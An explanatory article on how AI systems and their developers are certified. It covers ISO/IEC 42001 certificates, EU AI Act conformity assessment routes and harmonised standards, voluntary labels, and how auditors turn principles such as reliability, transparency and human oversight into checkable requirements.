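# Certifying the Trustworthiness of AI Systems: How Audits and Certificates Are Designed, Adapted and Verified

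## What an AI certificate states and who issues it

An AI certificate is a written statement by an independent body that an AI system, or the people or organisation behind it, meets stated requirements. Buyers ask for certificates because they usually cannot check a seller's promises themselves, and sellers pay for them to win those buyers. Certificates for electrical safety and quality management have existed for decades, but those for AI are much newer, and their issuers differ a good deal in what they examine.

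### Reading one certificate

In October 2025 the American auditing firm A-LIGN issued a two-page certificate to Automation Anywhere, a Californian company that sells office automation software. A bank considering buying one of the company's AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) might receive this certificate with the salesperson's offer.

A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) clearly gives some of the information the bank wants. It certifies the company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A-LIGN made its certification decision on 21 October 2025, and the certificate expires on 21 October 2028. A-LIGN commits to monitoring the company in between.

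A-LIGN assessed the company's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that support its AI products. The scope covers all the AI-based automation products that the company delivers to customers, including models it built itself, models it rents from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and "AI Agent based automation products", so the agent seems to be included. But A-LIGN adds in the small print that the certificate "shall in no way imply" certification of any product, process or service, inside the scope or outside it, and forbids the company to put the certification mark on its products.

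The bank has therefore learned a little about how Automation Anywhere organises its AI work, but not how often the agent gets a task right. To see which of the standard's controls the company applies, the bank would have to ask for a separate document, the Statement of Applicability, because the certificate gives only that document's version number and date.

Other issuers use similar wording. LL-C's *Certificate* (2026) for the Danish company Auditdata "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". It also includes unusually detailed dates. Auditors were last on site on 2 April 2026, and LL-C made its decision a week later. The first follow-up check is due within a year of that decision, and the certificate is valid until April 2029.

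A certificate's scope can be narrow. In LRQA's *Certificate of Approval* (2026), the British IT firm ANS Group is approved under the same standard as a user of another company's tools, Copilot and Copilot Studio, and for the services it sells around them. A buyer who saw only "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on both companies' websites could not tell that ANS uses a supplier's assistant while the other company builds AI agents. A buyer harmed by relying on the certificate also could not expect compensation from LRQA, which accepts liability only towards parties that have signed a contract with it.

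### Who assesses, and who checks the assessor

The terms used in certification come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which also published ISO/IEC 42001. The broadest term, conformity assessment, means any demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements, though the outcome can be negative. An audit is one way to get the evidence. The auditor gathers information about the object and judges it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand. Someone then reviews the evidence, decides whether it is good enough, and issues a statement. ISO and IEC call this certification only if the statement comes from a third party; a provider's statement about its own product is a declaration.

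Who counts as which party depends on interest and control:

- A first-party assessment is the work of the provider, or of the person or organisation under assessment.
- A second-party assessment is the work of someone with a user's interest. If the bank sent its own engineers to test the agent, that would be one.
- A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the object.

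An audit by an outside consultant is still a first-party audit if the consultant works on the company's behalf and under its control, so an "external audit" advertised by a vendor may be first-party.

A certification scheme sets the rules for which objects it covers, which requirements apply and how assessors check that they are met. Its owner may be a government, a trade association or the certification body itself. Accreditation is a third party's formal confirmation that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work.

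Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the certification body Schellman, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists ISO/IEC 42006, a standard specifically for bodies that audit AI management, among the documents that certifiers must satisfy. ANAB's accreditation of Schellman gives a reader more reason to believe Schellman's certificate, but it adds no finding about Anthropic's models.

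### What the certificate is about

ISO and IEC allow almost anything to be the object of an assessment, from a material to a claim. For AI, the objects that matter are models, systems, processes, organisations and people.

A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. Developers always embed it in further software, as Cremers, Englander and colleagues point out in *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. The system is this larger whole, and the same model can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. The Maltese government's scheme, launched in 2020, was designed to certify a system for one particular use. Applicants had to name a responsible administrator and, in most cases, add two pieces of software: a "harness" to control how the system behaves in specified failures, and a logging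 unit kept physically in Malta. By May 2021 nobody had applied, according to *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021).

A process certificate covers how people develop, test or maintain a system. A-LIGN, LL-C and LRQA assessed organisations through their management systems. Certificates for persons are based on an exam. Fraunhofer's *Data Scientist Specialized in Trustworthy AI*, for example, covers fairness, privacy and deliberate attacks on models, among other topics, and Fraunhofer marks it as outside its accredited area. Cihon and colleagues rate such certificates low, partly because the methods candidates learn go out of date quickly.

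The bank could easily mistake a finding about Automation Anywhere's management system for a finding about its agent. Suppose the company required every agent to complete at least 90% of a set of test tasks before going on sale. An auditor who inspected the records and found that staff always followed this rule could correctly report no fault with the management system. But the agent could still fail one task in ten, and a bank that uses it to move money might tolerate only one failure in ten thousand.

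### Why certificates exist at all

The economist George Akerlof gave the classic explanation in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which asks what happens when sellers of used cars know the cars' quality and buyers do not. In his example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and each buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold.

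At any price *p* in that range, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. The average car on offer is worth 1.5 × *p*/2 to a buyer, or three quarters of *p*, so nobody will pay *p*. Lowering the price does not help, because the best of the remaining cars then leave the market too, and so no trade takes place at any price.

Akerlof's argument about cars carries over fairly well to AI agents. If buyers cannot tell a careful developer who spends months on testing from a careless one who spends the money on a better demonstration, both sell at the same price and the testing earns nothing. An outside check can separate them, provided that careless developers fail it. Akerlof recognized this condition in writing about schools as certifiers of talent, where he added that the certifying establishment "must be credible".

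A large bank can try the agent for a month, and that may be enough to judge plain accuracy. Cihon and colleagues identify attributes that a trial would miss. Some, such as bias against a small group of customers, show up only over more observations than any single buyer makes. Others, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the system before release, can't be seen from outside at all. They call this second kind "Potemkin attributes", and an assessor needs inside access to check them.

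How much a certificate tells a buyer depends on how many bad systems also obtain it. Suppose every good system earns the certificate, a share *b* of bad systems earns it too, and a share *m* of all systems on the market is bad. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a certified system is good is

(1 − *m*) / ((1 − *m*) + *m* × *b*).

If all good systems and a third of bad ones pass certification, the certificate's value to a buyer depends on how many systems on the market are bad. When 60% are bad, choosing a certified system raises the buyer's chance of getting a good one from 40% to 67%. When 90% are bad, the chance rises from 10% to only 25%, so a certified system is still probably bad. If every bad system passes too, the certificate doesn't improve the buyer's chance.

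In an experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people each made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons") 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy label that a third of the lemons shared with the good systems.

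When 30% of the AI systems in the pool were lemons, or poor-quality systems, the label helped people get about 1.2 more answers right out of every ten. The gain fell to about 0.8 with 60% lemons, and with 90% it was too small to distinguish from chance. The label helped people choose better systems when they delegated, but it did not make them delegate more often. Another group, facing 90% lemons, could see exactly which system was good but still delegated only 58% of its decisions.

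This is decent evidence that buyers can use an imperfect signal, but it covers only the buyers' half of the argument, because prices were fixed and there were no sellers to react. The lemons were also far worse than a coin toss, so avoiding them was more valuable than it would be in most real markets.

### Why learned systems are harder to certify

An auditor of a payroll program can find the line of code that computes overtime, though this is slow work in a large program. A learned system has no such line, because a training algorithm produces its behavior by adjusting the model's internal numbers, often millions or more, until the outputs fit examples supplied by developers.

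The white paper *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), from the inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA and Johannes Kepler University Linz, calls the resulting system a "glass box" rather than a "black box". The term is reasonable because anyone with access can reproduce every numerical operation. But people cannot grasp how all the operations together lead to a decision, so an auditor can see every operation and still not know what the system will do with the next input.

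Most of the evidence has to come from testing the system on examples. The results predict later performance only if later inputs come from the same unchanging process as the test data. A loan model that did well on applications from a boom may do badly in a recession, even if the test was sound and the model has not changed. Winter and colleagues restricted their certification procedure to low-risk applications that learn from labelled examples, where the task is easiest to define.

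The system itself can also change. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) quotes the EU AI Act's definition, which covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Many systems do not learn while in use, but their owners and their owners' suppliers update them. Automation Anywhere rents some of its models from other companies. If one of those companies replaces a model in 2027, the agent may behave differently while its certificate still has a year left. Certification bodies deal with this through surveillance, the repeat checks they make to keep a certificate valid.

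### What "trustworthy" covers

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines the term as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". That leaves open which expectations. After comparing existing assessment frameworks, Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, arrived at the first seven of these dimensions, and Kowald and colleagues add the eighth:

- **Fairness:** the system does not treat people or groups unequally in ways that law or ethics rule out.
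- **Autonomy and control:** people can supervise the system and step in.
- **Transparency:** people can understand the system and the reasons for its decisions.
- **Reliability:** the system performs well, including on odd or incomplete inputs.
- **Security and safety:** the system withstands attackers and does not injure people or damage property.
- **Data protection:** personal data stay private, and their use is lawful.
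- **Environmental and societal impact:** energy use and wider effects on society stay within acceptable limits.
- **Accountability:** it is clear who answers for the system's decisions.

The list is a convention. Five of the six people who wrote the first paper also worked on the second in the same year, where they listed six requirements and treated environmental impact as a background concern. A buyer who sees "trustworthy" on a certificate should therefore ask which dimensions the assessor examined.

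Robustness is the ability to keep performing well when inputs or conditions are disturbed. Resilience includes robustness and adds the ability to fail safely and recover. For example, a robust delivery robot still recognises pedestrians through a dirty camera lens. If the lens gets too dirty for that, a resilient robot detects the problem, stops at the kerb, and continues after someone has wiped the lens.

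### From catalogues to certificates

Researchers wrote catalogues of requirements well before many companies held certificates. Fraunhofer IAIS named six audit areas in 2019, the European Commission published a self-assessment list of 135 yes-or-no questions in 2020, and TÜV AUSTRIA and Fraunhofer both published audit catalogues in 2021. Cihon and colleagues surveyed seven certification programmes and proposals that spring and found none for management processes. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in 2023, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. In November 2024 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, became the first major cloud provider to announce an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and it passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, followed in July 2025. By March 2026 BSI, a British certification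 body, held accreditation for this work from American, British and Dutch authorities (BSI, 2026). The certificates held by AWS, Anthropic and Automation Anywhere cover how the companies manage their AI applications, while Fraunhofer and TÜV AUSTRIA had set out to examine the applications themselves.

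## Choosing between a legal assessment, a management-system certificate and a voluntary label

The law may require a company that sells AI systems to assess them. Customers may also ask the company for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and several organisations may offer it labels for its website. The legal duty comes first, because no certificate or label can replace an assessment that the law requires.

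In the European Union, whether an AI system needs a legal assessment depends mostly on what it is for. Suppose a supplier offers a bank an AI agent. If the agent copies figures from invoices into the accounts, the AI Act requires no assessment. If it scores loan applicants, the Act treats it as high-risk, and the supplier, as its provider, will have to assess it before sale. If the bank buys the invoice agent and turns it into a loan scorer, the bank legally becomes the provider and takes over the duty to assess it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, then requires the original supplier to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one.

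### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

The first group of high-risk systems covers those intended for uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and remote biometric identification as examples. A provider may conclude that its system in a listed area poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasons and register the system. The rules for this group apply from 2 December 2027.

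The second group is AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product law must require third-party assessment. The 2026 amendment excludes AI that serves only convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people. The group would include lift software that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger, but would not normally include software that shortens waiting times. The rules for this group apply from 2 August 2028.

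The European Parliament and Council postponed the original dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready in time. Many summaries still give the old dates, so a provider should check a current text, such as the marked-up version in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly after it. If even one unit was lawfully sold before that date, all later units of the same design are also exempt. A supplier that first sells a loan scorer in November 2027 could therefore go on selling the same version for years without the assessment. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

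### The routes through the AI Act

The 2026 amendment rewrote the Act's paragraph on products and left the procedures for Annex III uses as they were in 2024. The routes are now these:

| System | Procedure | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as credit scoring and recruitment | Annex VI | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
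| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | A notified body |
| AI in toys, lifts, medical devices and similar products | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added | Usually a notified body |

Under Annex VI, the provider checks its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing, data handling and the like) against Article 17 of the Act. It reviews its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. It also verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which is a first-party declaration, and no outsider needs to see the file unless an authority asks for it.

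So no independent body checks these systems before they go on sale, even though they can significantly affect the lives of borrowers, job applicants and students. The legislators explained in the Act's preamble that they thought it wise to limit professional certifiers' role at first, because certifiers had experience with product safety but little with these other risks. That is a fair argument for a transition, but certifiers will not gain the experience if they get none of this work.

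Annex VII requires an assessment by a notified body, which is designated by an EU country. The provider submits documents on its quality management system and on the AI system with its application, and the notified body examines both. The body gets access to the training and test data where necessary. It can demand further evidence or tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It may examine the trained model, including its parameters, only after other reasonable means have failed. If the system meets the requirements, the body issues a certificate. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

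Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric systems follow this route. These are systems for remote identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. The list excludes software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority (the public body that enforces the rules for products on sale) takes the place of the notified body.

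The amendment also makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment of a biometric system that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model or puts into a very large online platform. The Commission must have a notified body carry out the assessment on its behalf, and the provider pays.

The manufacturer of a regulated product follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law, and the assessor examines the AI requirements and the quality management system as part of it. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the AI Act, it can still do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or specifications set by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system. If a system is both a regulated product and an Annex III use, the product procedure applies.

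Machinery no longer follows this route. Instead, the Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. It must also specify by August 2027 where other product laws already protect people equally well, so that manufacturers can skip the duplicate AI requirements. A manufacturer planning for 2028 does not yet know exactly what its assessor will examine.

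### What a harmonised standard gives a provider

The Act sets broad requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy for high-risk systems, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission described how this works in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, which is known as the presumption of conformity.

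A provider gets the presumption of conformity by following the standard and does not have to buy a certificate. The standard is optional, but a provider that takes another approach must show, without the help of the presumption, that its approach satisfies the law.

The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management, written by the European organisations CEN and CENELEC. Their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard's requirements for AI providers in any sector to set up and maintain a quality management system. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

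EN 18286 corresponds to Article 17, which concerns the provider's organisation. The requirements for the AI system itself are in other articles, which EN 18286 does not cover. A company selling face recognition that has followed only EN 18286 therefore still needs a notified body, because its right to assess itself depends on following standards for the system. EN 18286 alone is also not enough for a lift manufacturer that wants to avoid an outside assessor.

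The same request from the European Commission covers standards for the system's data, documentation, transparency, oversight and accuracy, which have been slow to arrive. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, scope and how they fitted together. A year later none of the standards had been published in the Official Journal. The Commission then had no plans to write its own specifications, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

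Assessment bodies are late too. The European Parliament and Council gave delays in national arrangements for conformity assessment as one reason for the amendment. The amendment also introduced a common list of codes for the kinds of AI a notified body may assess. For example, a body that wants to assess live face recognition would apply for the codes for remote biometric identification and for image and video. AI agents come under "emerging AI technologies".

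Bodies already designated under product laws may temporarily assess AI in those products if an authority has checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The preamble to the amendment limits this power to 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the product rules apply. If national authorities process the applications slowly, manufacturers could find few assessors available when they need them.

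### Who writes the standards

In practice, most providers will comply by following a cited standard, so it matters who drafts it. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman about the CEN and CENELEC committee that drafts the AI standards. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the complaint said that the Commission had not required the two organisations to reveal who the committee's members were and whose interests they represented, that the minutes were closed to the public, and that big technology companies prevailed. The complainant relied on a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and a 2024 judgment that there is an overriding public interest in access to them.

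The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It said that drafts and minutes were therefore not law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules that bind its own expert groups, because the rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge. In a statement attached to the reply, CEN and CENELEC defended their rule that working documents stay inside the cooperating bodies. They pointed out that every finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where all interested parties can comment through the national members, and that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards.

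The Commission's legal argument is coherent for drafts and minutes but weaker for the names of employers, since publishing those seems unlikely to reduce CEN and CENELEC's sales much. The Commission also wrote that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. Outsiders cannot check this claim because it is based on a questionnaire whose results are on a platform with restricted access, the membership list shows no employers, and the Commission has no official statistics.

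An association representing small businesses leads the committee's working group responsible for the quality management standard, and a trade union representative chairs the group on inclusiveness. This is some evidence that big technology companies do not run the committee. But an organisation can lead a group without having the staff to attend every meeting, and the Commission acknowledged that the cost and length of the process make it difficult for such organisations to participate.

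The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. The Ombudsman then asked the Commission to ensure more openness at the organisations that draft the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but the request is not binding.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate adds

To earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an organisation sets a policy for its AI work, assigns responsibility for it, assesses the risks, considers how its systems may affect individuals and society, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, event logs and suppliers. The organisation may leave out controls that do not fit its work, but it must give its reasons in a Statement of Applicability.

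The standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, which already covers impartiality and the conduct of audits. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that certifiers must have people who understand both auditing and AI systems, including their risks, and must allow enough time to audit the AI work. Even a good auditor of factory records should therefore have further training before auditing a developer of medical AI.

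The certificate still vouches for no single system, because ISO/IEC 42001 contains no pass mark for accuracy or anything else and the organisation chooses for itself how much risk it will accept. Auditors also work from samples. Suppose a company sells 40 AI products and skipped its own required tests for four of them. An auditor who picks five products at random and inspects their records will miss all four with probability

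(36/40) × (35/39) × (34/38) × (33/37) × (32/36) ≈ 0.57.

So the audit is more likely than not to find nothing wrong, and the buyer of one of the four untested products receives the same certificate as everyone else. The audit can still be useful, since it would probably catch a company that skips tests on half its products.

The certificate does not satisfy the AI Act's quality management requirement either. The European Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 and rejected it because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in how they define risk and in what the management system is for. In ISO standards, risk means any uncertainty that may affect the organisation's objectives, which can include lost sales, while under the Act it means harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A company that already holds the certificate can no doubt reuse many of its procedures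 for EN 18286, but it has to check them against the Act's purpose.

### Voluntary labels

A label is a seal whose owner sets the requirements and decides who may display it. The programmes below differ in nearly everything else. IEEE is an international association of engineers, and the Swiss label comes from the Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation in Geneva. Know Center is an Austrian research company that awards its own seal. Korea's certification has a basis in the country's AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 2026.

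| Programme | Object | Criteria | Assessor | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE CertifAIEd | An AI product, or a person | Accountability, transparency, privacy, algorithmic bias | An assessor authorised by IEEE; an exam for persons | Three years for persons |
| Swiss Digital Trust Label | A digital service, with or without AI | 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users | An outside auditor | Three years, with yearly checks |
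| Know Center seal | An AI tool, service, system or model | Seven, listed below | Know Center | 24 months |
| Certification under Korea's AI Basic Act | AI systems, above all "high-impact" ones | Safety and reliability; the Act sets no detailed list | Certifying organisations that the government may support | No period fixed in the Act |

The Know Center seal is the closest to a certificate for a single AI system. Its criteria are data protection and security; transparency, explainability and fairness; human oversight; digital sovereignty; economic viability; sustainability; and "digital humanism". Some of these would matter to the bank with its loan scorer. Economic viability might matter if the bank fears that the supplier will go out of business, but a profitable system can still treat applicants badly. "Digital humanism" is a broad idea about technology serving people, so two assessors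 could easily disagree about whether a loan scorer has it. Accuracy and reliability are not among the seven headings, so the bank should ask whether the assessors measured either.

It should also ask how independent the certifier is. Know Center requires an assessment from the research or prototype phase, then carries out its own expert review, and afterwards relies on the certificate holder's regular self-assessments. It calls itself an independent certification body, but if it had also done the earlier work for the same client, it would partly be judging a project it had helped with.

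The Swiss label has the opposite limitation. An outside auditor checks the service against a fixed list of criteria, but these apply to digital services in general. An online shop can earn the label without using any AI, and one that does use AI only has to answer a few questions about algorithms.

Korea's certification is voluntary, but the law encourages it. Companies offering high-impact AI, such as systems for medical care or loan decisions, must make an effort to get certified in advance, and public bodies must give certified products priority when they buy. A supplier that sells mainly to Korean ministries might therefore want this certificate before any other.

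### Matching the claim to the assessment

The route a supplier takes determines what it may truthfully tell customers. After an Annex VI assessment, the supplier of the loan scorer can state that it has assessed the agent itself and declares that the agent conforms to the AI Act. It should not call the agent "certified", because no third party has examined it. Buyers can check whether a notified body took part in the assessment by looking at the CE marking, which every high-risk system must carry. If one did, its identification number follows the mark.

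Following EN 18286 gives a supplier a legal presumption that its quality management complies, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an outside body has certified how it manages its AI work. For a supplier with a limited budget and European customers, the technical file for the loan scorer should probably come first, since the law will require it and a careful bank will want to see its test results. EN 18286 comes next because of the presumption. ISO/IEC 42001 is worth paying for if customers ask for it by name, as buyers outside the EU may well do, and a label is worth paying for if a particular customer values it.

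## Writing requirements that an auditor can check

Whether a supplier assesses its own loan scorer or pays an outside body to do it, the assessor needs a list of requirements. "The system shall be reliable" is too vague to be one of them, because two competent auditors could examine the same system and disagree about whether it passes. Someone has to turn the principle of reliability into statements that an auditor can find true or false.

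### From a principle to evidence

The Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) and the Swiss certification company CertX have developed a certification scheme that does this. Billeter, Brunner and colleagues, in *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*, apply it to software that finds vehicles in photographs of construction sites. The application is hypothetical, but the researchers trained and tested a real model, using almost 13,000 images. These are the stages between the principle and the evidence:

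| Stage | What it settles | In the vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The quality people want | The system shall be reliable |
| Objective | What the supplier has to do | Define measures of performance for normal conditions |
| Criterion | The measure, and the value that counts as success | Precision above 90%, averaged over seven types of vehicle |
| Means of compliance | The accepted way to show it | Choose suitable measures, state the expected results and justify the choice |
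| Evidence | What the auditor looks at | The written justification and the test results for each type |

Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct. The researchers say they set the 90% goal arbitrarily because they wanted to demonstrate the scheme, not build the best possible detector. They trained the model until its average precision passed 90% on images reserved for tuning. On the final test images, the seven precision figures average 87%, so the model missed the goal.

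Choosing the criterion takes the most judgement. The stated goal is for precision, which does not account for vehicles that the model misses. Recall, the share of the vehicles present that the model finds, was 59% for mobile cranes. If the software is supposed to warn workers about cranes, missing four in ten is a much worse fault than raising a few false alarms.

Winter and colleagues give a starker example. If 100 of 10,000 patients have an illness, a program that declares everybody healthy is 99% accurate but never finds a sick patient. An auditor therefore has to check whether the criterion makes sense before looking at the score, and TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue includes an entry for this check.

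The means of compliance need the same scrutiny. In the vehicle example, all the means listed under the objective are written statements. A supplier could meet the objective by choosing its measures, stating what it expects and justifying both, even if the model performed badly. The scheme must also require that the model reach the stated value.

### Measured properties, procedures and documents

What an auditor can find out depends on the kind of requirement. For a loan scorer, the three kinds might look like this:

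- A measured property: the scorer correctly predicts repayment for at least 85% of the past loans in a test set.
- A working procedure: each month, staff compare the scorer's predictions with actual repayments, and they stop using it if the errors exceed a set limit.
- A document: the supplier describes where the training data came from and who checked them.

Fraunhofer's catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), uses the same division. It marks each measure a supplier can take as a test, a process, documentation or a combination of these. For a test, the supplier has to report the data and the set-up as well as the result. Documentation must show a competent outsider why the measure works.

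A measured property is the easiest to check, because the auditor can repeat the test. Staff may ignore a well-designed procedure, so the auditor has to look for evidence that they followed it, for example by asking for the comparison they made last March. This evidence doesn't exist before the system goes into use. Poretschkin and colleagues allow a positive result at this stage if the planned procedures would be sufficient, and recommend that any assessment during operation investigate whether staff follow them. A certificate issued before launch can therefore rest partly on monitoring that is planned but hasn't yet been done.

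Documents on their own are the weakest evidence, because a supplier can thoroughly document a poor decision. They are still necessary because, for example, an auditor cannot judge whether a test is meaningful without a record of where its data came from.

Winter and colleagues observe that in an audit, checking that a process exists is often more constructive than verifying that it is correct. This saves time, but auditors can sometimes verify correctness with little extra work. Suppose developers must keep training and test data apart. The auditor could read their written procedure, or could compare the two files and count the records that appear in both. The count takes a few minutes for a modest data set, and it would reveal a mistake that the procedure failed to prevent.

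### Testing whether explanations are true

Most transparency requirements are met with documents. In *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, Denzel, Brunner and colleagues apply the ZHAW and CertX scheme to a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions by diagnosis, such as melanoma. The first of three transparency objectives is to define who needs explanations, and they name physicians and developers. The second is to define what kind each group needs. Both need explanations of single diagnoses, and developers also need explanations of the model's overall behaviour. The third is to define which methods will supply these explanations, and they choose two established techniques, SHAP and CAM.

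An auditor can confirm that all of this is documented, but whether the choices are right is a matter of judgement. For example, the groups exclude patients on the reasoning that only experts may need to understand the model's predictions. That may be acceptable where a physician explains every diagnosis to the patient, but it would not be if a clinic sent results straight to patients' phones.

The explanations can be tested. SHAP gives each part of the photograph a number that shows how much that part raised or lowered the model's score for a diagnosis. For one melanoma, Denzel and colleagues found that the numbers seemed to match the signs doctors look for, such as an asymmetric shape and an irregular border. This is encouraging, but an explanation can make medical sense without describing what the model did.

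To check whether an explanation is accurate, an auditor can cover the regions of the photograph that it marks as important and run the model again. If the explanation is accurate, the model's melanoma score should fall much further than when the auditor covers random regions of the same size. The auditor would repeat this over a few hundred photographs. The test is imperfect because a photograph with covered patches looks unlike anything in the training data, and the model may react to that. The check is simpler for a loan scorer. If the explanation for a rejection is "income too low", the auditor raises the income in the application and sees whether the score changes.

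In *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, a white paper on TÜV AUSTRIA's current catalogue, Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) argue that no current explanation method can establish that a model relies on the right features, though some can reveal that it relies on wrong ones, such as a watermark in the corner of an image. In their audits they have met developers who became overconfident because an explanation highlighted the middle of the object. They have also found suppliers who used explanations to show users how far to trust a prediction, when the suppliers should have estimated its uncertainty. An explanation requirement is therefore more useful for finding faults than for proving that there are none. Denzel and colleagues add that research on metrics for explanations is still lacking, which makes it hard to set a pass mark.

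### Testing whether people catch errors

*AI Assessment in Practice* (Forster, Schilling and colleagues), a later account of the ZHAW and CertX scheme, sorts AI systems into four levels of human oversight. At the first, the AI only assists and people make every decision. At the second, it works partly on its own, but a person has to confirm or correct what it does. At the third, it works almost entirely on its own while someone watches and occasionally overrides it. At the fourth, people only set it up.

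A loan scorer whose rejections an officer must confirm belongs to the second level. An auditor needs documents to check, for example, whether the officer has the authority to disagree with the scorer, and the system's logs to check how long officers spend on each case. If the median is four seconds, officers are probably confirming rejections without really reviewing them.

Schweighofer and colleagues say that users' control over a system cannot be given a numerical threshold. That seems true of whether an officer feels free to contradict the software, but an auditor can count how often officers catch the software's mistakes.

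Suppose the auditor gives officers 200 past applications, including 20 on which the scorer is known to be wrong. The officers spot 6 of the 20 errors, or 30%, and wrongly overrule the scorer on 9 of the other 180, or 5%. If the scorer is wrong on 5% of applications in daily use, the officers would leave 70% of those errors in place, or 3.5% of all applications. They would also add new errors on 5% of the remaining 95%, or another 4.75%. The bank would get 8.25% of its decisions wrong, compared with 5% if it simply followed the scorer.

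The supplier could truthfully write that a person reviews every decision, even though the review makes the decisions worse. The auditor therefore needs to know both how many errors the officers catch and how many correct results they overrule. Real performance may be even worse, because officers who know they are being tested probably pay more attention than usual.

### Fraunhofer: requirements derived from risk

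Fraunhofer's catalogue, first published in German in 2021, is more than 160 pages long and covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Poretschkin and colleagues divide these into 19 risk areas. Reliability, for example, has separate areas for normal inputs, disturbed inputs, inputs the system was never meant to handle, uncertainty estimates, and changes over time.

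The assessor first rates the need for protection on each dimension as low, medium or high, depending on how much damage a failure could do. If the rating is low, the assessor does no further work on that dimension. For example, the assessor can skip fairness for software that checks car bodies for dents, but would surely rate it high for software that scores loan applicants. The rating for reliability can never be low, because a system whose errors did no harm could be replaced by one that gives random answers.

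For each remaining risk area, the assessor analyses the risks of this system, sets objectives and chooses criteria for them. The supplier then documents what it has done about the data, the model, the surrounding software and the system's operation, and the assessor judges whether this meets the criteria.

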